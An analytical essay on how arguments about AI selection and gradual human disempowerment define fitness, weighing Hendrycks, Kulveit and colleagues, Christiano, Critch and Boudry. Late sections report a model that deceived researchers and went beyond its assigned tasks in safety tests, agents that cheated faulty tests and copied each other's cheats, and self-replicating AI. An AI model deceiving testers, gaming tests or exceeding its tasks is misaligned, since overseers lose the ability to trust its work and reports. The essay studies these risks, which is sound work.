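Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows how these measures can conflict. Users downloaded Google's Chrome for features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, and he treats the downloads as propagation. Microsoft issued the last version of its Internet Explorer browser in 2022 and moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. If we count users, each person who chooses Edge over Chrome makes Chrome less fit. If we count copies of the shared technology, each copy of Edge makes that technology fitter. If we count surviving companies, Microsoft is still a success,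 even though it gave up Internet Explorer.

An appendix comes closest to combining copies and persistence in one number. It says that AI agents become fitter by using more free energy, which resembles Van Valen's measure, or by having their information "occupy more space-time volume". If each copy takes up the same space, a thousand copies that last a year are as fit as ten copies that last a century, because both come to 1,000 copy-years. In lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks speaks of maximising the logarithm of this volume. Taking the logarithm doesn't change how known volumes rank, but it makes a gamble worth less than its average outcome. An even chance of 1 or 100 copy-years averages 50.5, but on a logarithmic scale it is worth the same as a certain 10 copy-years, and so less than a certain 20.

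Persistence and copying can also conflict. Hendrycks writes that an AI that does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. This is true by definition only if "propagate" means "last". An agent that does one job and then deletes itself could be copied more than any other program, provided customers kept starting new ones. Hendrycks allows for something similar in the appendix, writing that a selfish agent might sacrifice itself to save others like it.

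None of these is a measure of influence, yet the conclusion is about the most influential agents. To get from "most propagated" to "most influential", Hendrycks must also assume that agents with many copies have a lot of influence, and they may not. The most downloaded model in the Hugging Face records that Laufer and colleagues studied was a detector of sexually explicit images, which only classifies pictures. Similarly, if 900 of a country's 1,000 AI agents were selfish and sorted customers' emails, while the other 100 were unselfish and set budgets, the selfish agents would have propagated most but would have very little influence.

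Hendrycks argues that an agent with more influence and resources serves its owner better, so more people adopt it. This makes influence a cause of propagation, but his conclusion requires a reason to expect that agents that propagate will be influential. His story of how companies might come to rely on AI offers a better reason. As agents prove themselves, companies stop checking their work and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. If the traits that win customers also win this kind of trust, the agents that spread will be influential too. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what companies choose to delegate and needs separate evidence.

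The measure changes again when Hendrycks compares AIs with people. He argues that AIs will be far fitter than humans because they think faster, learn more and replicate sooner, but only replication is a form of propagation. He also treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over humans. But a weaver doesn't have fewer children just because a machine takes their job. Automation reduces people's share of the work, which is closer to market share than to reproduction.

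The population in his argument is sometimes AI agents and sometimes the companies that use them. Selection may act on an agent, its design or the information it carries. He measures time mainly in generations, and expects that AI generations could be so short that millions or billions fit into one human lifetime.

### What Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation establish

Hendrycks supports his argument with three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. These are variation, inheritance and differential success, which also let the quick method spread among the ten bakeries. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three, and that the Price equation formally justifies each condition. He concludes that selection is therefore assured and that the only open question is how intense it will be.

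If agents differ in how readily they deceive, new agents resemble old ones, and deception affects how many copies people make, then selection will act on deception even if nobody intends it. A developer could therefore end up with many deceptive agents without trying to build any.

But the three conditions do not determine which traits selection favors. If customers made more copies of honest agents, all three would still hold, and selection would make deception rarer. The Price equation doesn't determine the direction either, because it is an identity that holds whether a trait spreads or disappears. So the direction of selection is in question as well as its intensity. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on his separate arguments about direction, such as the one about weak rules.

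His appendix gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which adds two requirements to those in the main text. The trait must help cause an agent's success, which rules out drift. Agents must also pass the trait on without "developmental bias", meaning that successors do not consistently differ from their predecessors in one direction. AI developers introduce such a bias whenever they retrain their systems. In the Hugging Face records, for example, developers often made the same kinds of change to the models they adapted.

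Suppose 20 of 100 agents are deceptive. Each deceptive agent leaves 1.5 copies on average and each honest one leaves 1, so the next generation has 30 deceptive agents out of 110, or 27 per cent. Developers then retrain the new agents and make 10 of the 30 honest, which leaves 18 per cent deceptive. Selection raised the deceptive share by 7 percentage points and retraining lowered it by 9. Deception declined even though the agents varied, resembled their predecessors and differed in fitness.

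Hendrycks would reply that competition also governs what developers change. He rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection, because people who choose AI systems mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection. But then an agent's fate depends on how much it helps its developer or owner compete, so the argument needs a measure of success for companies as well as for AI agents.

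The claim that selection favours selfish agents is also partly circular. Hendrycks describes selfish organisms as those that tend to increase the chance of their own information's propagation, and he defines fitness as propagation, so selfish agents are fit by definition. An honest program that people copied because it was honest would count as selfish too, unless the word also implies harm to others, and Hendrycks says only that selfish behaviour is "often" at their expense. Replacing "selfish" with an independent trait, such as how readily an agent breaks rules, avoids this problem. Testers can measure that trait before anyone sells the agent, and rule-breaking might help an agent because it widens the choice of actions. The claim would be false if rule-breakers sold no better than other agents.

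### Rivals that need fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, that reason weakens. They write that anyone who resists the pressure to use fewer people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Their argument does not assume that AI systems are selfish.

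Kulveit and colleagues use displacement to mean different things for different populations. They predict that companies that keep strict human oversight will be at a "significant competitive disadvantage", but do not say whether this means lower profits, slower growth or closure. Their reasons mainly concern growth. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, so investors have reason to fund companies that can expand this way. The most natural reading is that companies relying on AI gain market share, but that is an inference.

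In arguments about structural AI risk, companies also change their own methods under competitive pressure. As with the bakers who switched to the quick method, this counts as selection only if the population consists of copies of a practice, in this case letting AI decide, rather than companies. That reading fits the arguments better, because people could lose control of the economy even if no company closed.

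For states, the measure is almost explicitly relative power. Governments adopt AI to "maintain their relative power", and those that rely on people for defence or economic development fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose citizens have the least say. This argument doesn't require any state to cease to exist, so the rarity of conquest since 1945 doesn't count against it.

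They state a measure outright only for culture. They treat ideas and practices as competing through "their ability to replicate and persist", which combines copying and survival. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is easy to copy, but AI companies usually alter their public models to suppress it, so in Ramsey and De Block's terms it is more transmissible than sticky.

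Kulveit and colleagues also measure fitness by the survival of groups. They argue that very harmful customs used to disappear because the communities that held them lost out to others, and that this protection fails once AI systems can spread a custom without human hosts. The protection may never have been strong, since selection among groups seems to have been slow in New Guinea.

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusions about people depend on the difference between absolute and relative success. Consumer spending, they note, makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. If people's spending doubled from 70 to 140 while the whole economy grew from 100 to 1,400 because AI-run companies traded with each other, people could buy twice as much as before, but their share would fall to 10 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle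 to meet their basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Evidence that AI-run companies are gaining share would support a prediction of relative disempowerment. It would not be enough to predict absolute disempowerment, which requires people's resources to shrink, because people's share can fall while their resources grow.

Later versions also emphasize shares and influence. *Position* (2025), which Kulveit and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference, again describes the danger as a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people might end up like the English aristocracy, who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. An aristocrat's share of wealth and influence could shrink even if he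 kept all his land.

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, saying only that the pressure to use fewer people comes "soon" and displacement "eventually". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. That assumption makes the time horizon very flexible, so a company could do well with human managers for ten years without refuting the prediction that displacement comes "eventually".

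### Earlier versions of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2002, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that "evolutionary development" might erode humanity's potential or its core values, possibly over a long period. He returned to the subject in a 2004 essay, "The Future of Human Evolution", but his measure of fitness is clearest in a later work. Bostrom (2009) writes that people's present instincts and preferences about having children are "not fitness-maximizing", and that evolution needs many generations to reshape them. Fitness here has to mean descendants, not wealth, because birth rates have fallen sharply in rich countries. But by 2014 he was also discussing a civilisation that keeps growing after it has optimised away human consciousness, and success there seems to mean growth.

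Allan Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism concerns whole societies. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, economic and military competition limits what can happen on a large scale, although anyone can make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while. This implies that a society's fitness is its economic and military strength, measured over a period long enough for uncompetitive choices to harm those who make them. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2024 article by MacInnes and others, which argues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". "Effective" also refers to economic and military strength here, since the article is about competition between states.

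*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) uses influence as the measure of fitness. It describes patterns that try to expand their influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to gain influence, so they can come to dominate a large system unless something suppresses them. The claim that seeking influence tends to bring it is not quite circular, because many people seek influence and never get it.

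AI systems are first selected in training, which keeps those that score well on an objective the developer has chosen. Scoring well is a good strategy for a system that seeks influence. People therefore deploy systems according to their training score, and the deployed systems with the most influence come to dominate. Christiano does not define influence. A reader's comment under the post takes it to mean growing "in power and numbers", but power and numbers can diverge, just as copies and influence do in Hendrycks's argument. Christiano uses another standard for states, predicting that those that slow down AI will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

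Critch's main example is the production web, a group of highly automated companies that trade with each other until they no longer need people. In the first version, software learns to do managers' jobs, companies that do not use it "begin to fall behind", and within a few years software and robots have replaced all the workers at most companies in the web. Competition selects for companies that produce faster. Production speed is an independent trait, because one can time a delivery without knowing which companies succeed. But Critch never says what the faster companies gain. Since they complete more deals and loosely aim at "maximizing production", his measure of fitness is probably growth in output.

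Counting offspring would work as a measure of fitness after all in the fastest version of Critch's story, which takes a little over a year. Each automated factory builds five more a day, so one could become about 280,000 within a week if none ran out of materials. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's later estimate of the general danger. In 2024 he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, with four fifths of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

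### Falling behind

Arguments about structural AI risk most often assume a relative measure of fitness, either a share of the economy or power compared with rivals. Christiano's cautious states and Critch's unautomated companies "fall behind", and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes the same thing happening to states and companies in different words. A company can fall behind while its profits rise, if its rivals' profits rise faster. Survival comes up mostly as a distant consequence, and profit mostly as a motive for adopting AI. Copying is central to Hendrycks's argument and to what *Gradual Disempowerment* says about culture, but not to that paper's arguments about companies and states.

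Of these writers, only Hendrycks defines fitness for AI systems, and he then uses several other measures. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a measure for culture and comes close to giving one for states. Christiano names influence as the measure but doesn't explain it. The table's measures for Dafoe, Critch, and the companies in *Gradual Disempowerment* are inferred from what the winners are supposed to gain, and Bostrom's is inferred from a remark about birth rates.

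| Argument | Population | What is selected | Measure of fitness | Time horizon | Passage that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | AI agents, and the companies using them | Agents, designs or information | Propagation (stated), then imitation, demand, persistence and influence | Many short AI generations | Fitness is "degree of propagation"; the conclusion concerns the "most influential" agents |
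| Kulveit and colleagues, on companies | Competing companies | Reliance on AI instead of people | Market share or growth (inferred) | "Eventually" | Strict oversight brings a "competitive disadvantage" |
| Kulveit and colleagues, on states | States | Reliance on AI instead of people | Relative power (nearly stated) | Open | States adopt AI to keep their "relative power" |
| Kulveit and colleagues, on culture | Ideas and practices | Ideas and practices | Copying and persistence (stated) | Open, but faster with AI | "Ability to replicate and persist" |
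| Bostrom | People | Instincts and preferences | Number of descendants (inferred) | Many generations | Preferences about children are "not fitness-maximizing" |
| Dafoe | Societies | Technologies and ways of organising | Economic and military strength (inferred) | Long | Uncompetitive choices are possible only for a time |
| Christiano | AI systems and other patterns | Influence-seeking behaviour | Influence (named but not defined), after a training score | Gradual, then perhaps sudden | Influence-seeking patterns can come to dominate large systems |
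| Critch | Companies | Automation and fast production | Growth in output (inferred) | From about a year to decades | Companies that do not automate "begin to fall behind" |

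## Do those arguments hold under other measures of fitness?

If fitness, in Hendrycks's sense, means the propagation that has already occurred, then "fitter AIs will spread" is empty, because the fitter AIs are simply the ones that spread. To escape the circularity charge, the arguments about structural AI risk have to name independent traits, and they do name some. Hendrycks's successful agents are cheap and loosely constrained, and the successful companies in *Gradual Disempowerment* need less human labour. These traits yield claims that evidence could refute:

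- A cheap agent wins more users than an equally good but more expensive one.
- An agent with weak constraints outperforms one that may never break a rule.
- A company that needs fewer people outgrows similar companies that need more.

The claim about cost is the easiest to believe, but it has the least to do with human control, since a cheap agent may be perfectly obedient. Selfishness, by contrast, bears directly on human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, describes selfish traits as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". People therefore lose influence to selfish AIs by definition, but whether such traits spread remains an open question.

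The claim about constraints can be tested, but the result depends on the measure of fitness. Suppose a delivery agent that ignores traffic rules saves a bakery £1,000 a year, and each year one in fifty of the bakeries using it loses a lawsuit that costs £100,000. The lawsuits cost an average of £2,000 per bakery each year, so the rule-breaking agent lowers average profit by £1,000 a year. If losing a lawsuit closes a bakery, about 18 per cent of the bakeries using the agent close within ten years. The law-abiding agent is therefore fitter by average profit or survival. But in any one year, 49 out of 50 bakeries with the rule-breaking agent do better than their law-abiding neighbours, so that agent spreads if bakers copy whoever did best last year.

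### Many copies, little power

There are between 700 million and a billion dogs, but only about a quarter of a million wolves. Both descend from ancient wolves, and the dog is thousands of times more successful by number of copies. Yet people decide where dogs may walk and which breeds are legal. Total mass is no better a guide to power than numbers. Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?* that people and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals. Livestock account for more of that than people do, but they have no power.

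So if success means copies, loss of human control does not follow without evidence that customers also give the most popular agents authority.

The arguments have a similar gap when fitness is measured by revenue. The money an AI system earns goes to the company that sells it, and that company can withdraw the system. Control is at risk only if customers pay more for systems that are harder to supervise or withdraw. They might, because supervision takes time.

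Fitness measured as a growing share of resources comes closer to implying a loss of control, but whether control is lost depends on who holds that share. Companies that rely on AI could produce nine tenths of a country's output while their human shareholders still appointed the directors and could dismiss them. If fitness instead means the share of resources that AI systems direct and people cannot take back, loss of control follows almost by definition. But downloads and sales are then weak evidence of which systems are fit, and it becomes harder to show that any particular trait increases fitness as the measure gets closer to power.

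Military strength may provide the most direct route, because if weapons that fire without waiting for an officer beat weapons that wait, then giving up control is the trait that wins. Boudry (2025) replies in *The Selfish Machine* that even hostile states would not want selfish AIs that refuse orders or turn on their makers. This is a good reason to doubt that armies would choose selfish systems, but it doesn't remove the danger in Critch's example of two automatic retaliation systems. Neither system in that example is selfish, but both governments chose a system that would act faster than people could intervene.

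Measuring fitness by persistence alone supports the weakest conclusion. Boudry points out, in reply to a reader, that computer viruses and worms have persisted since the 1980s without taking over the internet. Hendrycks observes that it is too late to shut down the internet and design a safer one, because too much depends on it. Persistence of this kind is a real loss of control, but only in the narrow sense that people cannot easily get rid of something, which is also true of the QWERTY keyboard layout.

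### Who does the breeding?

Boudry and Friederich, who are philosophers, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. They deny that this gives any reason to expect selfish AIs. Their argument starts from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. A process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions:

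- Fidelity: copying is accurate, but not so perfect that nothing new appears.
- Smoothness: a small change in a member's traits makes a small difference to its success.
- Intrinsic causes: success depends on a member's own features and not on accidents.
- Specialisation: some parts reproduce and others do not, as with an animal's egg cells and its muscles.

Empires are a marginal case, because successful ones grow but rarely leave distinct offspring. Boudry and Friederich think AI is marginal too. Companies borrow ideas from each other, which mixes lines of descent, and engineers often replace a whole design instead of making small changes to it. Most importantly, people with foresight choose which variants to make and which to keep.

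That last difference supports their main charge, that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument that selection applies to AI relies on conditions that cover any selection, including a farmer's. But to show that selection produces selfishness, he relies on animals that no breeder chose, such as lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that leave their eggs in other birds' nests. When people choose, the result depends on what they want. Breeders have often wanted meek, obedient dogs, and owners usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding.

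For Boudry and Friederich, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

The standard fits dogs imperfectly, because most of the world's dogs roam free and choose their own mates. These dogs still pose no threat to human rule, so control over reproduction is not the only thing that keeps people in charge of them. People are also much cleverer than dogs, and they may not keep that advantage over AI.

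Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must make technologies more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider unsafe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. These cases show only that competition can reward safety when buyers or regulators notice danger and punish it. Boudry attributes the trend in nuclear power mainly to public fear of radiation.

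Danger may be harder to notice in AI. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and therefore more ways to fail, and that engineers understand the inner workings of their models less well than those of an aircraft. They answer that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes, but they also mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

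They concede that Hendrycks's conclusion would be reasonable if AI systems began to copy themselves without human choice, which they call going feral, and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They add that highly intelligent AIs might plan their own successors, in which case selection would still not be blind. That affects whether the process counts as Darwinian, but people would have lost control of it either way.

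### The argument in 2026

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the debate in a 2026 paper, *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. The researchers think current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves.

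In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that people still wrote the coding tests that determine which of those agents have offspring. To the objection that thousands of users now modify open models, he replies that these users are still breeders, however many there are. Medieval farmers bred crop varieties without a central plan, and differences in breeders' tastes make it less likely that every line will evolve in the same direction.

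Müller and colleagues also object that farmers select animals for traits such as milk and fur, which do not affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry counters that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent with a bank account and internet access has many more ways to act against its owner.

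In July the exchange turned to what breeders can observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this in *What Does AI Want?* but says it was true of all breeding until recently. He also denies that current models deceive in the biological sense, because once a company has deployed a model, "nothing about its future propagation" depends on whether it deceives anyone.

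This leaves out selection before deployment. A company that tests its models and rejects the dishonest ones makes deception rarer, but it may also make the remaining deception harder to catch. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidate models are honest, 30 deceive clumsily and 10 deceive skilfully. Tests catch 27 of the clumsy deceivers and one of the skilful ones. Of the 72 models that pass, 12 are deceptive, so the deceptive share falls from 40 to 17 per cent. But nine of those 12 are skilful, so the share of skilful deceivers rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Boudry could cite this result because breeding reduced deception, and his critics could cite it because breeding favoured the kind that is harder to detect. Which effect matters more depends on how good the tests are and how much damage a skilful deceiver can do.

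The two sides disagree less about self-copying AI. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but he expects an endless contest between such agents and their hunters, as with computer viruses, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he admits the exception that people drove many large animals to extinction, which is awkward because people were the more intelligent side.

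Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Anyone who wants to test the distinction needs thresholds too, because without them one side can call a self-modifying agent domesticated since people wrote its tests, while the other calls it nearly feral since it writes its own code.

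### When the breeders compete

The best reply to the domestication argument is in an appendix to Hendrycks's own paper. People may choose which AI systems to build, but pressure from rivals limits their choices. Hendrycks argues that competition shapes most of these choices more than concern for safety does.

Suppose one dog breeder sells calm guard dogs and another sells aggressive ones. If customers pay more for aggression, the first breeder has to switch or close. People still choose every mating, but aggressive dogs spread through selection among breeders, regardless of what either breeder would prefer.

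Boudry answers that harm of this kind comes from human motives such as profit, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive, and not from blind evolution. He is right, but such motives are enough to create structural AI risk. Cigarettes sold well because they were addictive, which harmed the people who bought them. The domestication argument shows that we can't conclude AIs will be selfish just because selection is occurring. It doesn't refute the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which works just as well if every AI system is as obedient as a sheepdog.

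Hendrycks's reply still needs evidence that companies lose something by keeping their systems honest and supervised, and that the loss is large enough to make them change or fail. Established manufacturers with low productivity often keep their market share for years, so one cannot assume that every disadvantage quickly reduces a firm's share. Hendrycks grants that some supposedly winning traits can backfire. An agent that hoards power may do worse than one that shares it with its offspring, and an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession.

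### What developers and agents have selected

OpenAI selected against deception in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was supposed to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), and competition should reward that kind of ability. But in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

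This is good evidence for Boudry's view that developers select against deception, because OpenAI gave up a product it expected to sell. It is less clear how much the company sacrificed, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case also gives Hendrycks some support, because OpenAI's training produced a deceptive model that the company did not want. Only a later round of selection removed that model, and such tests cannot remove deception they fail to detect.

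Agents can also spread bad behaviour that no developer selected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

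The models did not change during these experiments. Cheating spread because agents imitated each other, so the number of copies of the model could have been the same afterwards as before. Boudry expects a Darwinian explanation of deception to involve many generations of agents, but here cheating spread in only a few rounds.

The acceptance rule accounted for much of the cheating. Of 68 lone agents who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with only four of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not told this. A company that pays for passed tests may therefore get cheating that it has expressly forbidden. Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

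In Ramsey and De Block's terms, cheating was highly transmissible but often not sticky. Vaid planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, who could see their neighbours' code. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but was at 12 per cent after three rounds where they posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating carried over more when the same agent continued in one conversation. On a new problem, 70 per cent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record.

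The model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. So the fitness of cheating depends on which models are in the population, and developers and their customers choose those. Vaid's results show that a harmful practice can spread without any selfish motive, though they do not show AI systems gaining power. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading among a group of agents through a message board, though the agents who found the board had probably already begun looking for ways to cheat.

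In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model that competitors distil is very fit if fitness is measured by imitation, but the copying may make its developer less fit if fitness is measured by profit. American companies, including OpenAI, have accused Chinese competitors of using distillation to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, so they may earn little from distillation and lose customers to the models it produces.

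Distillation also limits what a cautious developer can achieve. OpenAI could shelve its own model, but it could not withdraw abilities that a competitor had already copied. The competitor would then decide which safeguards to add. This supports Hendrycks's reply about competing breeders, although it does not show whether buyers prefer the version with fewer safeguards.

### Do companies and states gain by needing fewer people?

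Hendrycks compares a company that refuses to automate to a clothing maker that insists on manual looms, but that is a case whose outcome we already know. Studies of industrial robots provide better evidence, because researchers could compare firms that adopted robots with other firms over the same years.

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years, while non-adopters lost jobs. Better firms were more likely to adopt robots in the first place, and the researchers tried to correct for this. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found a similar pattern in France, where adopters grew partly by taking business from competitors.

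If fitness means growth, these results support the claim that firms fall behind when they do not automate. But the Spanish adopters also increased their workforce by about 10 per cent, because their output grew so much that they needed more people even with roughly a tenth fewer workers per unit. The robots replaced people who weld and lift and left managers in charge, so a study of robots cannot show that a company gains by letting machines make its decisions.

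Evidence on AI is thinner and less favourable to the argument. Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. The survey gives no sign that firms using AI had begun to drive out the rest, though it came before the most capable agents of 2026 and may already be out of date.

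Replacing managers with AI may give firms an advantage that does not show up in their profits. Suppose a loaf costs 90p to make and sells for £1.00, and an AI system that replaces the bakery's manager cuts the cost to 80p. The first bakery to use it doubles its profit per loaf to 20p. Once most bakeries have it, competition may push the price down to 90p, which returns their profit to 10p. A bakery that kept its manager, or went back to one, would then make no profit. A researcher who compared the industry's profits before and after would still find no gain from replacing managers. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues can therefore hold even when profits do not rise, provided that the cost saving is real and that customers do not pay extra for human management.

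The measure of fitness matters even more for states. Kuwait in 1990 was rich, drew most of its revenue from oil and hardly needed to tax its citizens. Relying so little on its people had served it well if fitness is measured by income, but not if it is measured by military strength. Iraq also depended on oil, but it had an army of about a million men and overran Kuwait within two days.

That comparison would change if machines could replace the soldiers. Ukraine has gone further toward this than most countries, using drones since 2022 to offset Russia's larger army. It still needs people to build and fly the drones and to hold ground, and in 2024 it lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 to draft more people.
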